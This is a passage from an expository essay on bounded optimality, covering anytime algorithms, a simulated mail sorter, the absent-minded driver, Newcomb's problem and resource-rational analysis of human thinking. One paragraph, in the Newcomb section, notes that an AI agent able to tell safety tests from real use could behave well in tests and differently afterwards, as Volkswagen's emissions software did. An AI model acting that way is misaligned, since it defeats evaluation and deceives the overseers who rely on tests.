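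$$S(i, t) = \max_{k < i} \big[ S(k, t - t_i) + (q_i - q_k)(1 - P_d(t)) \big]$$

where $k = 0$ means that no procedure ran before. For the random deadline between 0 and 10 seconds, the entries are as follows.

| Last procedure | Finishing time | Best value | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 2 s | 0.24 | 0.3 × 0.8 |
| Medium | 5 s | 0.25 | 0.5 × 0.5 |
| Medium, after Quick | 7 s | 0.30 | 0.24 + 0.2 × 0.3 |
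| Slow | 7 s | 0.21 | 0.7 × 0.3 |
| Slow, after Quick | 9 s | 0.28 | 0.24 + 0.4 × 0.1 |
| Slow, after Medium | 12 s | 0.25 | 0.25 + 0.2 × 0 |
| Slow, after Quick and Medium | 14 s | 0.30 | 0.30 + 0.2 × 0 |

Adding the highest-quality procedure at the end never lowers the score, so the algorithm only has to find the highest value among the entries that end with Slow. That value is 0.30, for the sequence Quick, Medium, Slow. Slow never finishes before the deadline in this sequence, so the designer can leave it out without changing the score.

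For $n$ procedures with a total run time of $L$, the work grows in proportion to $n^2 L$. With 40 procedures that take 1 to 40 seconds, $L$ is 820 and $n^2 L$ is about 1.3 million, which is a small calculation. It becomes large if the run times are long and measured in very fine steps. John Binder showed in 1994 that an algorithm needs exponentially many queries in the worst case if each query to the deadline distribution covers only a single time, so some growth of this kind is unavoidable for such algorithms. Some distributions require less work. If the deadline is equally likely to come in the next second however long the machine has already waited, the work grows only with $n^2$.

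The value of a sequence can also be found from what Russell and Subramanian call its performance profile, a curve showing the quality of the action the machine would take if the deadline came at each moment. For Quick followed by Medium, the curve is at 0 for the first 2 seconds, 0.3 for the next 5 and 0.5 for the last 3, so the area under it is 3.0. When the deadline is uniform over the 10 seconds, the expected score is this area divided by 10, or 0.30. Maximising the expected score therefore means maximising the area.

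Researchers now train language models to maximise the same quantity. *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) trains models that write out their reasoning before they answer. During training, the method picks a random limit on the length of the reasoning, cuts the text off there and has the model answer from what it has written so far. The method aims to maximise the expected score over all the limits. If the limits are drawn uniformly, this is akin to maximising the area under the curve of score against reasoning length. Unlike the dynamic programme, the training is not guaranteed to find the best program.

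*Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (2026) criticises this method for keeping the distribution of limits fixed while the model's abilities change. Russell and Subramanian define the distribution of deadlines as part of the task. A trainer may have good reason to vary it during training, but the model's final score should use the limits it will meet in practice.

### The simulated mail sorter

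Russell and Subramanian tested their method on a simulated mail sorter. The real machine they had in mind, described by Bernhard Boser and colleagues in 1992, read addresses with a single neural network on a chip. Russell and Subramanian asked whether a sequence of networks would do better.

The simulation had 40 candidate networks, with run times from 1 to 40 seconds. By assumption, a network that runs for $t$ seconds reads a fraction $1 - e^{-0.9t}$ of addresses correctly, which is 59% after one second, 93% after three and over 99% after six. A correctly sorted letter scored 1 and a misread one 0. The program could also reject a letter, which took no time. A herald announced each new letter, so the machine could always act in time to avoid a jam.

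They compared four policies, each of which rejected the letter if no network had finished:

- The best sequence of networks, found by dynamic programming.
- The best single network.
- A network whose run time equals the average gap between letters, which they describe as finishing in 50% of cases.
- A network short enough to finish in 90% of cases.

The measure was utility per second, which accounted for accuracy, rejections and speed. The best sequence and the best single network both scored highest at about six letters a minute, where the sequence scored about 7% more. The sequence needed no extra hardware, so the gain came entirely from a better program.

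The two rules of thumb were less reliable. The 90% network did badly when letters arrived less than about three seconds apart on average, but matched the best single network when the average gap was over four seconds. The 50% network matched the best single network when letters came very fast, but did far worse when the average gap was over five seconds.

At slower arrival rates, the sequence gained mainly by rejecting fewer letters. Longer networks could hardly improve on 99% accuracy, but starting with a short network meant the machine usually had an answer when the next letter came early. In another test, Russell and Subramanian kept the average gap between letters at 20 seconds and changed how much the gaps varied. The sequence's score hardly changed, and its lead over the best single network grew as the gaps became more variable.

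The 7% gain depends on the assumed accuracy curve, so it does not predict the gain for a real sorter. The proof of optimality also covers only fixed sequences of these networks. A program that ran a second network only when the first gave a low-confidence reading could do better, but this simple machine cannot run it. Russell and Subramanian expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve for larger sets of programs.

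### Learning the procedures

So far the designer has known the quality of each procedure. A designer with no ready-made procedures has to learn them from examples, and may then choose the wrong program. The learned procedures may be worse than the best ones possible, and errors in estimating their quality may lead the algorithm to put together the wrong sequence.

Russell and Subramanian's method learns one procedure for each possible run time. It assumes that the procedures come from a suitable finite language, but assumes nothing about what the correct rule looks like. Michael Kearns, Robert Schapire and Linda Sellie showed in 1992 that, for some languages, a learner can come close to the best rule of a given complexity. The number of examples the learner needs grows only polynomially with the complexity and the precision required.

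Suppose that each learned procedure is within $\epsilon$ of the best one for its run time, with a probability of at least $1 - \delta$, and that each quality estimate is within $\epsilon_q$ of the truth, with a probability of at least $1 - \delta_q$. The learning theorem states that the resulting program $l$ satisfies

$$V(l_{\text{opt}}, M, \mathbf{E}) - V(l, M, \mathbf{E}) \leq \epsilon + 2\epsilon_q$$

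with a probability greater than $1 - m(\delta + \delta_q)$, where $m$ is the number of procedures in $l_{\text{opt}}$. The theorem covers known deadlines, fixed costs of time and random deadlines.

The proof first replaces each procedure in $l_{\text{opt}}$ with the learned one that has the same run time. The resulting sequence $s$ is at most $\epsilon$ worse than $l_{\text{opt}}$. The algorithm may choose another sequence $l$ because it underestimates $s$ by up to $\epsilon_q$ and overestimates $l$ by up to $\epsilon_q$, so $l$ is at most $2\epsilon_q$ worse than $s$. If the learned networks are within 0.02 of the best and the estimates are within 0.01 of the truth, the sorter loses at most 0.04 per letter.

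The stated probability is slightly too high. The algorithm chooses among all the learned procedures, so a bad estimate for any of them, even one outside $l_{\text{opt}}$, could make it choose the wrong one. With 40 networks, three of them in $l_{\text{opt}}$, and both $\delta$ and $\delta_q$ at 0.001, the formula gives 99.4%. Requiring good estimates for all 40 lowers this to 95.7%.

This is easy to fix. By a standard bound, testing a network on about 38,000 letters gives an estimate within 0.01 of the true value with 99.9% probability, and testing it on about 50,000 raises that to 99.99%. But the theorem assumes that the designer already knows the run times and the distribution of deadlines, and that the new mail resembles the training mail. The learning also takes place before the sorter starts work, so it uses none of the sorter's time.

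### Does the designer inherit the problem?

Critics can object that bounded optimality only moves the difficulty from the agent to the designer. The agent no longer has to work out the best use of its time, but the designer has to find the best of an astronomical number of programs. If optimal deliberation was intractable for the agent, optimal design seems at least as hard.

Russell replies that sorting a trillion items is a huge job, but designing an algorithm that does it about as efficiently as possible is fairly easy. The designer solves one problem for a whole class of inputs and leaves the work on each input to the algorithm, so a hard task need not be hard to design for.

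Merge sort, which students learn in introductory courses, splits a list in half, sorts each half the same way and merges the results. It needs at most about 38.9 trillion comparisons to sort a trillion items, and no method based on comparisons can guarantee fewer than 38.4 trillion.

But bounded optimality requires the best program, and merge sort is only close to it. The best program is hard to find even for short lists. A simple counting argument shows that sorting 12 items takes at least 29 comparisons, but Mark Wells needed an exhaustive computer search in 1964 to show that the minimum is 30. The minimums for 16, 17 and 18 items remained unknown until *Lower Bounds for Sorting 16, 17, and 18 Elements* (2022) proved that they are 46, 50 and 54.

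The number of comparisons is also only a rough guide to how long a program takes on a real machine. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) looked for better programs at the level of individual processor instructions. Their system, AlphaDev, learned to build sorting programs one instruction at a time, with rewards for correctness and speed. Compared with the best known programs of the same type, it reduced the number of instructions from 18 to 17 for sorting three items and from 46 to 42 for five. For four items, it matched the existing 28.

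These programs went into a widely used C++ library. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (2023) gives a simple hand-written alternative to the three-item program. In one test on 32,768 short lists, the alternative took about 6% less time than AlphaDev's program, after subtracting the time needed to read the lists. A single run with one compiler can't settle which program is faster in general. Still, if specialists can't easily identify the fastest way to sort three numbers, we can't expect to identify $l_{\text{opt}}$ for chess.

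Russell's reply therefore works best for designs that are optimal up to a constant factor, a weaker standard that he and Subramanian also developed. Even then, a design is useful only if the constants are reasonable. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes an algorithm that shows what can go wrong. Given any well-defined problem, it spends a tenth of its time searching for proofs that some program solves the problem within a certain time bound. It spends another tenth calculating those bounds, and the rest running the program with the lowest bound found so far. For large enough inputs, it takes at most about five times as long as the fastest program with such a proof, provided the time bound is quick to calculate.

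This algorithm would leave a designer almost nothing to do. But no agent with a deadline could use it, because it has to find the proof first, and Hutter's bound on that search exceeds $10^{300}$ steps for a proof 1,000 bits long.

Hutter also cites a theorem by Manuel Blum that, for some problems, every program that solves the problem can be replaced by a faster one. But $l_{\text{opt}}$ still exists, because the faster programs keep getting longer and eventually no longer fit in the machine.

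A more serious challenge comes from cognitive science, where several theories hold that people decide quickly because evolution gave them efficient ways of deciding. In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) ask how hard it would be for evolution to find these ways of deciding. In their formal version of the problem, the designer has a set of situations, a set of actions and a score for each action in each situation. The designer must find a decision-making architecture whose average score reaches a given minimum while using an acceptable amount of resources.

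They prove that this problem is NP-hard for three kinds of efficient architecture: simple rules of thumb, specialised modules, and "resource-rational" methods, which trade the quality of a decision against the computation it requires. On the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, no method, including random variation and selection, can reliably solve large problems of this kind in a reasonable time. By contrast, an agent that maximises expected utility by trying every possibility is easy to design, because a short program can describe the procedure. But that program, like the chess program that searches to the end of the game, is far too slow to use.

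This result bears directly on Russell's suggestion that designing for a whole class of problems can be easier than solving them one by one, because Rich and colleagues' designer is already working on a whole class of situations and still faces a hard problem. The problem remains hard even when the architecture only has to be good enough rather than optimal.

Moving the work to the designer does have a practical advantage, because the designer does it once and without the agent's deadline. The dynamic programme for 40 networks needs about 1.3 million steps, but a sorter that runs around the clock at six letters a minute uses the result 8,640 times a day, so even a much longer calculation could be worthwhile. An agent that had to choose its own computations would have to repeat the work for every letter.

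NP-hardness also concerns the worst case. It rules out a method that works quickly for every design problem, but particular problems can have a structure that makes them easy. Merge sort works quickly because two sorted lists are easy to combine, and the mail sorter's dynamic programme does so because only the last procedure and the finishing time matter. Rich and colleagues suspect that the world must be "friendly" in some such way, since people manage to act sensibly in it. Russell's example shows that a hard task can have an easy design problem, but a designer still has to find helpful structure in each new task, and some tasks may have none.

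## Judging actions and judging programs

Russell and Subramanian define perfect rationality in two ways. Their verbal definition requires the best action at every instant, while their formal definition requires the best agent function over a whole life. The two definitions always agree for an agent without limits, and the proof of this also shows why they can disagree for an agent that forgets or has to spend time thinking.

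### Bellman's argument

The standard proof comes from the mathematician Richard Bellman, who developed dynamic programming in the 1950s. Let $h$ be the record of everything the agent has perceived and done so far, and let $V^*(h)$ be the highest expected lifetime utility it can still achieve. At the end of its life there is nothing left to choose, so $V^*(h)$ is the expected utility of the life it has had. Before that,

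$$V^*(h) = \max_a \sum_o P(o \mid h, a)\, V^*(hao)$$

where $hao$ is the record after action $a$ and percept $o$. An action is best at $h$ if it achieves this maximum.

Suppose an agent function takes a suboptimal action at some record it can reach. Replacing that action with a best one, following it with best actions, and leaving the rest of the table unchanged raises the expected score by the improvement times the probability of reaching that record. The original function was therefore not optimal. For example, the two-button device earns 8.6 if it presses a first and then takes the best actions available, and 9 if it looks first.

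Conversely, suppose an agent function takes a best action at every record it reaches. Then no other function can do better at the last step, so none can do better over the last two steps, and so on back to the first percept.

"Best" here assumes that the agent will also act well later. Testing an action by changing one row of the table and leaving every other row as it was is not enough. A device that always presses a passes this test in every row it reaches, because looking once and still pressing a whatever it sees would earn 5.4 instead of 6. Its fault is in rows it never reaches, where it has seen B and presses a anyway. With those rows corrected, looking first becomes worthwhile. If the one-row test covers unreached rows too, only optimal agent functions pass it. The economists Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) call this the "no single improvement" property in *On the Interpretation of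 Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*.

The whole argument relies on changing part of the table without disturbing the rest, which requires three things:

- The agent remembers its percepts, so no row comes up twice in one life.
- Thinking costs nothing, so every combination of rows is available.
- The environment responds only to what the agent does, so a row has no effect until the agent reaches it.

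### A device that forgets

With a perfect look, the two-button device earns 9 with two bits of memory and 6 with none. The best deterministic one-bit program earns 7.4 because it can't remember having seen B, so in setting B it looks at every other step, five times in all. An observer with a full record would call the last four looks mistakes, because the first had already revealed the setting. But all five come from the same instruction, which is to look if the memory is in its starting state and the percept is blank. Without that instruction the device would never look, and could earn at most 6.

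Randomising helps slightly. Suppose that in this situation the device looks with probability 0.6 and otherwise presses b. In setting A it now takes longer to find out where it is, and its average score falls from 9 to 8.33. In setting B it wastes fewer steps on looking, and its average rises from 5 to 6.11. Overall it earns

$$0.6 \times 8.33 + 0.4 \times 6.11 \approx 7.44$$

The machine needs an external source of randomness for this. A program that generated its own random-looking numbers would need memory to keep track of them, and the machine has none to spare.

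An agent with full memory never gains from randomising. Each row of its table comes up at most once in a life, so a random choice there earns a weighted average of what the available actions would earn, which can't exceed what the best of them would earn. The one-bit device uses the same instruction many times in one life, so its expected score depends on the square or higher powers of the probability of looking, and can be highest when that probability is between 0 and 1.

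Piccione and Rubinstein call an agent absentminded if it can't tell apart two moments on the same path through life. They prove that randomising at the moment of action can be strictly better only for such an agent. Tossing a coin beforehand to choose between two deterministic programs doesn't help even an absentminded agent, because the result is an average of the two programs' scores.

The same problem arises when many copies of a program act at once. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) describes a recommendation system that runs on many phones and can't communicate with its operators for a day. The operators want to learn which content works. If the system were deterministic, it would show every user the same thing and the operators would learn very little, so each copy should choose at random.

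### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example is a driver planning a late trip home. Leaving the highway at the first junction leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), leaving at the second leads home (payoff 4), and continuing past both leads to a motel (payoff 1). The junctions look alike, and at the second the driver won't remember having passed the first.

If the driver can't randomise, the best plan is always to continue, which earns 1. A driver who continues with probability $p$ at each junction has an expected payoff of

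$$4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2$$

This is highest at $p = 2/3$, where it is 4/3. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) uses a version in which only leaving at the second junction counts as success. The chance of success is then $p(1-p)$, which is 1/4 with a fair coin and zero for either fixed rule.

The dispute is over how the driver should reason at a junction. Suppose the driver has no coin and plans to continue. The junction seems equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving has an expected payoff of 2, which is better than the motel. But a driver who leaves here would also have left at the first junction, so this must be the first, where leaving leads to disaster.

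A coin does not remove the conflict. Under the best plan, the driver reaches the second junction on two trips out of three, so any junction is the first with probability 3/5. Suppose the driver can now choose a new $p$ for the rest of the trip. Its expected payoff is

$$\tfrac{3}{5}(4p - 3p^2) + \tfrac{2}{5}(4 - 3p)$$

This is highest at $p = 1/3$, where it is 1.8, while keeping the original plan gives 1.6. So the driver would abandon the best plan at the first opportunity, without learning anything unexpected. The only plan such a driver would keep is to continue with probability 4/9, which earns 1.19 per trip.

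In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry deny any inconsistency. They argue that a driver at one junction controls only the action there and must take the action at the other as given. If the driver continues with probability 2/3 at the other junction, the current junction is the first with probability 3/5 and the second with probability 2/5. Leaving now is then worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing now is worth 2 at the first junction and 1 at the second, so its expected value is 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6. The driver therefore has no reason to depart from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that every optimal plan passes a test of this kind.

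Poor plans can also pass the test. Suppose a device presses button a or button b, then forgets which one it pressed before choosing again. Pressing b twice scores 2, pressing a twice scores 1, and pressing one of each scores 0. A plan to press a both times passes the test, because changing either press alone lowers the score to 0. A device with a memory would have a separate row for having already pressed b, and Bellman's argument would lead to the better plan through that row.

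Schwarz (2008), in a draft called *The Absentminded Driver*, objects that the test gives the driver too little guidance. A driver who expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other junction is indifferent between all the options at this one, so it is unclear why the driver should be sure of continuing with probability 2/3 there. The test also doesn't rank the alternatives for someone who has only a fair coin, whereas the original calculation gives this coin a value of 1.25 per trip on average.

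Wei Dai, in a blog post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, asks why the driver shouldn't recall or recompute the best plan at each junction and carry it out. A commenter on the post explains what goes wrong with calculations made at the junction. In a hypothetical 900 trips under the best plan, the driver leaves at the first junction on 300 and gets nothing. The other 600 earn 1,200 in total, so the average is 1.33 per trip. But those 600 trips each pass two junctions, so an average over all 1,500 arrivals counts their payoffs twice and comes to 1.6. Choosing $p$ to maximise this second average gives a $p$ of about 0.53, which earns only 1.28 per trip.

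The odds of 3 to 2 are still correct for bets that pay out at every junction, unlike the driver's payoff for getting home, which comes only once per trip. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) imagines a passenger in a car that leaves the highway with probability 1/2 at each junction. A ticket costs $30 and pays $100 if the car passes both junctions. A single ticket bought before the trip loses $5 on average. But a passenger who buys one at every junction gains $5 per trip on average, because they hold two winning tickets whenever the car passes both.

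In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), their reply to critics, Piccione and Rubinstein maintain that no single analysis is correct, because the model doesn't specify what the driver can control at a junction. They had already accepted that committing to the best plan is the right rule. That is enough for someone designing a driver, who chooses the program before the trip and scores it by its payoff per trip. The designer's answer is therefore 2/3 however the dispute turns out.

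Finding the best plan is harder when the agent's memory is imperfect. If the agent has full memory, an algorithm can find the best plan in time that grows polynomially with the size of the tree of possible histories. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues show that with imperfect memory the problem is NP-hard, even if the agent makes at most three decisions and can't tell any of them apart. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried a commercial solver that guarantees the best plan when it finishes, but it finished only on tiny problems. Their faster methods search for plans that pass the one-action test, so they may return a poor plan.

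### When thinking has a cost

Now suppose the agent remembers everything but has to compute its actions. King (2025), in *The Bellman equation does not apply to bounded rationality*, contrasts following the best policy with always choosing the best action. These are equivalent with unlimited computation, but when computation is limited, there may be no program that always chooses the best action. Which action is best may also depend on how much computing the agent has done. King gives the example of an agent whose computer gives off heat, which may do better to think less on an extremely hot day.

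King illustrates the difference with SHA-3, a standard method of scrambling data that is easy to run and very hard to reverse. An agent receives 512 scrambled bits and has to guess how many times the digit e appears in the original when it is written in hexadecimal. King chose one original and scrambled it, so King knows that the answer for that string is 10. A program that can't reverse the scrambling can do no better than guess the same typical number every time. King gives that number as 32, but 512 bits make only 128 hexadecimal digits, and e is one of 16 possible digits, so it should be 8.

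A commenter found a more serious flaw. Several originals can produce the same scrambled string under SHA-3, so a string may not have a unique original. The example needs an invertible function, so that each string has exactly one original, but one that is too hard to invert in practice. King agreed and suggested a random permutation.

With that repair, the string determines the answer, and a perfectly rational agent answers 10. A limited program that always answers 8 is right only about one time in seven. Its designer could add King's string as a special case, but an 8-megabyte memory holds only about 131,000 of the $2^{512}$ possible strings of this length. The chance that any of them comes up is negligible, and searching the list takes time. King therefore guesses, without proof, that a program that always gives the same answer is close to optimal.

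Bellman's argument fails here because the rows are no longer independent. Improving the answer for one string may make the table infeasible, or leave the program that produces it with less time or memory for other rows. This is why Russell and Subramanian ask for optimal programs rather than optimal actions. No program on the machine could meet a standard that demanded the best action for every string.

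### When the environment predicts the agent

Bellman's remaining condition fails if the environment responds to how the agent would act, not just to what the agent does. The best-known case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent sees two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and a closed one, and can take both or only the closed one. Beforehand, a predictor put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

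*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) considers a predictor that is right 75% of the time. An agent that takes only the closed box can expect 0.75 × $1,000,000 = $750,000. An agent that takes both can expect 0.25 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $251,000, so the best policy is to take only the closed box. But when the agent chooses, the closed box is already full or empty, and taking both gives $1,000 more either way. Causal decision theory judges an action by what it causes, so it recommends taking both.

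In Bellman's proof, changing a row affects only what happens after the agent reaches it. Here, changing the row for "two boxes on the table" also changes the probability that the closed box is full. Russell and Subramanian's environments exclude this, because each next state depends only on the present state and the action. If we let the starting state depend on the agent function, we can still look for the function with the highest score, but that function no longer necessarily takes the action that causal decision theory recommends.

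If a designer writes the program before the predictor examines it, the designer can accept causal decision theory and still have the program take one box, because the choice of program helps to cause the prediction. But Cooper and colleagues point out that if the prediction depends on an agent's DNA at birth, causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes from any point of view after the birth.

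Newcomb's problem is closely related to the absent-minded driver. As Yudkowsky notes in *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma*, poor memory alone makes the driver's two decisions match. A predictor can create the same situation by running the agent's program in advance. One model of the 75% predictor tosses a coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor fills the closed box at random. If it lands tails, the predictor runs the program in a simulation and fills the box if the program takes only one box.

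An agent that can't tell the simulation from reality should then allow for being in the simulation. Cooper and colleagues calculate the probability of this in two ways, getting 1/4 and 1/3. Even at 1/4, taking one box is better by 0.25 × $1,000,000 − 0.75 × $1,000 = $249,250, so causal reasoning now favours the best policy too. They extend this approach to many other problems, but show that it can't always work if the prediction jumps when the agent's probabilities change only slightly.

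Safety tests can have the same structure. Developers test AI agents in simulated environments before deployment, and Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues observe that this works only if the agent can't tell the test from the real world. Otherwise the agent can behave well in the test and differently afterwards, as some Volkswagen diesel cars did with software that detected emissions tests. In terms of Bellman's argument, the software gave the cars a separate row for the test.

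### What can be said of a single action

King concludes that we can call a whole policy boundedly rational, but not a single action. We can still measure how much worse an action is than the perfectly rational one given the same percepts. This measure is useful to a designer who wants to know how much a faster machine might improve the results, but a large difference doesn't show that the program is a bad one for the present machine.

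Asking for the best program for that situation alone doesn't help either. Russell and Subramanian note in a footnote that metalevel rationality and bounded optimality coincide if the designer builds the agent for a single decision in a single situation. If a machine will only ever receive King's string, the best program prints 10 without calculating anything. The machine's limits no longer matter because the designer has already calculated the answer.

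An action reveals a fault in a program if another program on the same machine would do better in that situation without losing as much elsewhere. Suppose a one-bit device has correctly stored that the setting is A but then presses b. Changing that instruction to press a takes no extra time or memory and raises the expected score, so the original program was not bounded-optimal. The repeated looks in setting B don't reveal such a fault, because removing them also removes the first look.

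The same test applies to a chess program that loses its queen to a simple trap. If a change to the code would avoid such traps and win more games overall on the same computer, the blunder was a sign that the program was poor. If checking for the trap would slow every move and lose more games than it saved, the best program for that computer may still lose its queen sometimes.

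## Other ways to state an agent's limits

The best program for one chess computer may not be the best for a slightly faster one. Critics can object that bounded optimality depends too closely on the machine, because any small upgrade may call for a new design. In the earlier example with three decision procedures, the best program for a 6-second deadline runs Medium, because Slow, which gives better answers, takes 7 seconds. If the machine becomes a sixth faster, Slow takes exactly 6 seconds and becomes the best choice.

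Theorists have responded by relaxing the definition, and also by describing an agent's limits without describing a whole machine.

### A machine k times faster

Russell and Subramanian relax the definition to asymptotic bounded optimality, which ignores a constant factor in the speed of the machine or the size of its memory. Computer scientists similarly ignore constant factors when they compare sorting methods by whether the running time grows like $n \log n$ or like $n^2$.

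Let $n$ measure the complexity of an environment, and let $V^*(l, M, n)$ be the lowest score that program $l$ gets on machine $M$ in any environment of complexity $n$. The program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are constants $k$ and $n_0$ such that, for every rival program $l'$ and every $n > n_0$,

$$V^*(l, kM, n) \geq V^*(l', M, n)$$

Here $kM$ is the machine $M$ made $k$ times faster. The program running on $kM$ must do at least as well as every rival running on $M$ in all sufficiently complex environments. Another version of the definition uses expected scores instead of worst cases.

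With the 6-second deadline, Slow meets this standard because it beats every rival once its machine is a sixth faster. Quick does not, because a faster machine makes it finish sooner but leaves the quality of its answer at 0.3. The standard therefore distinguishes programs that fall short only because their hardware is too slow from programs that would fall short on any hardware.

Asymptotic bounded optimality is much less useful to a designer who cannot replace the machine. The program Slow is asymptotically bounded-optimal, yet on the original machine it misses every 6-second deadline and scores nothing. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with such a program for a nontrivial task unless $k$ were enormous, but the definition sets no limit on $k$.

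They also prove that the usual notion of an optimal algorithm is a special case of asymptotic bounded optimality. If a task gives no credit for a wrong answer and less credit for a right answer the longer it takes, a program is asymptotically bounded-optimal for that task exactly when its worst-case running time is within a constant factor of the best possible. Merge sort meets this condition among comparison-based sorting methods.

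### One program for every deadline

A designer may know the task but not how much time the machine will have. Russell and Subramanian build a single program for this case, using a construction that Russell had developed with Shlomo Zilberstein. The program runs the best procedure for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then for 4, 8 and so on, and keeps the best answer so far.

None of Quick, Medium and Slow finishes within 1 second. Quick is best for deadlines of 2 and 4 seconds, and Slow is best for 8, so the universal program runs Quick twice and then Slow. On the original machine, this sequence takes 11 seconds. If the deadline is equally likely to be any time between 0 and 10 seconds, the universal program scores 0.24, compared with 0.30 for the best sequence.

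On a machine four times faster, this program finishes Quick after 0.5 seconds and Slow after 2.75, and scores 0.575. At every moment, its answer is at least as good as the one the best program would have on the original machine. But it isn't the best program for the faster machine, because running Quick once and then Slow would score 0.595 there.

The factor of four comes from two doublings. Suppose a rival gives its answer at time $t$. The universal program has a procedure designed for a deadline of at least $t$ but less than $2t$, and this procedure's answer is at least as good as the rival's. The deadlines for the earlier procedures add up to less than this procedure's deadline, so the program finishes the procedure before $4t$. A machine four times faster therefore finishes it before $t$. If the procedures are only asymptotically optimal, the factor is four times the largest of their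 constants.

The universal program also needs a rule for when to stop. If a herald announces the deadline, the program stops then. If utility falls by a fixed amount every second, the designer must give the program an aspiration level, the answer quality at which the best program for that rate of loss would stop. When the loss is 0.1 per second, the best program runs Quick alone, so the universal program should stop once it has an answer of quality 0.3. This resembles Simon's satisficing, but the designer derives the aspiration level from an optimal program.

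Russell and Subramanian tried the construction on the simulated mail sorter. On a machine four times faster, the universal program had higher throughput and accuracy than the best program on the original machine, for every distribution of arrival times they tested. This agrees with the theorem but does not show that a designer with only one machine should use the universal program.

The construction may be more useful for building large systems from parts. Zilberstein and Russell showed that an algorithm can divide a known amount of time among the parts in a number of steps proportional to the size of the system, if the parts form a tree with a limited number of branches at each point. The same doubling method then extends this result to an unknown amount of time.

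Russell and Subramanian speculate that good designs will remain stable over a fairly wide range of machines. They exclude machines so small that a slight upgrade changes the best design, and machines so powerful that they can compute the ideal decision.

### Prices instead of caps

Another approach sets no limit on the agent's computation but imposes a utility penalty for using it. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) compares agents penalized for the complexity of their programs with agents that have a fixed number of memory states, and notes that a suitable penalty can have the same effect as a cap on states.

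The charge may have to be an odd one. The table shows why for the ten-step device with two buttons, assuming it can't randomise.

| Memory states | Score | Score after paying 1.5 per state | Score after paying 2 for the third state only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 4.4 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 9 | 4.5 | 7 |

If every state carries the same penalty, two states are never the best choice. The device should use three states when the penalty is below 1.5 and only one when it is above 1.5. A designer who wants two states to be the best choice has to make the penalty for the third state especially large.

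Raising the stakes can also change how many states a device should use under a price, but not under a cap. At a price of 2 per state, the device should buy one state. If each point becomes worth twice as much, it should buy three. A device with a cap of two states uses the same program either way. Wei Ji Ma and Michael Woodford make this point about models of the brain, some of which fix the amount of a resource while others let it vary at a cost. An experimenter can therefore try to tell the two kinds of model apart by changing the rewards.

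### Resource-rational analysis

Psychologists have used prices of this kind to explain how people think. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, begin with bounded optimality and replace the machine with a human brain. The best mind is the one with the highest expected lifetime utility among all the minds that the brain could support. Because nobody can calculate this for a whole life, they divide life into episodes and look for the best mental procedure, or heuristic, $h$ for each kind of episode:

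$$h^* = \text{argmax}_h \; \Big( \mathbb{E}[u(\text{result})] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}(h)] \Big)$$

The cost represents what the person could have gained by using the same time and mental resources for something else. The formula resembles the value of computation, but people need not calculate it before each decision. Lieder and Griffiths propose that people have already acquired good heuristics through evolution, development and learning, and usually just apply them. Rich and colleagues proved that finding such heuristics can itself be intractable. Lieder and Griffiths do not expect people's heuristics to be perfectly resource-rational.

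One application is to anchoring, the tendency for a person's estimate to stay too close to a number they have just considered. In the resource-rational account, people start from that number and adjust it step by step until another step is no longer worth the time. Suppose an estimate starts 16 units off and each step halves the error. The person loses 1 point for each unit of error that remains and 1.5 points for each step. The first three steps reduce the penalty for error by 8, 4 and 2 points. A fourth would reduce it by only 1, so the person should stop with an error of 2. If the person loses 3 points for each step, they should stop after two steps, with an error of 4.

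The account therefore predicts more bias when delay is penalized more heavily and less when errors are. Experiments that varied the two penalties separately found this pattern. But *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, by Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, reports no evidence that people adjust from an anchor in a single direction. If people don't take these adjustment steps, a calculation of how many they should take cannot explain the bias, even if it predicts the right trend.

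In chess, it is easier to measure how much an agent loses by taking time to think. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues, 2025) analyses more than 12 million games from the site Lichess. For each position, it uses the chess engine Stockfish to estimate how much better a move would be after a search to depth 15 than after a search to depth 1. This difference is the benefit of thinking in that position, and it is zero when the obvious move is also the best.

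Players took longer over positions where the benefit was larger, and this relationship was closer among stronger players. It was also closer when the researchers calculated the benefit using only information the players had when they chose. Russek and colleagues then measured how much using clock time harms a player's prospects. A simple model that included this harm reproduced the general pattern of thinking times.

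This is good evidence that players tend to think when thinking helps, but it doesn't show that they think for the best length of time. A player could produce the same pattern by slowing down whenever a position looks complicated. Lieder and Griffiths describe experiments with a simpler task, in which people watch moving dots, judge whether more are going left or right, and try to earn as many points per second as possible. People wait longer before answering than they would under the best stopping rule.

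*Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty* reports a controlled experiment with 99 online participants, who received $3 plus a bonus of up to $4 for their performance in one randomly chosen round. Under time pressure, uncertainty and expected reward influenced their choices less, and they repeated earlier choices more often. Choices that explored uncertain options also took longer than choices of options with high expected rewards. The study interprets these results as a sensible saving of effort. However, many theories predict that people in a hurry will think less carefully, so the results are only weak evidence for this explanation over others.

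### Can a cost explain anything?

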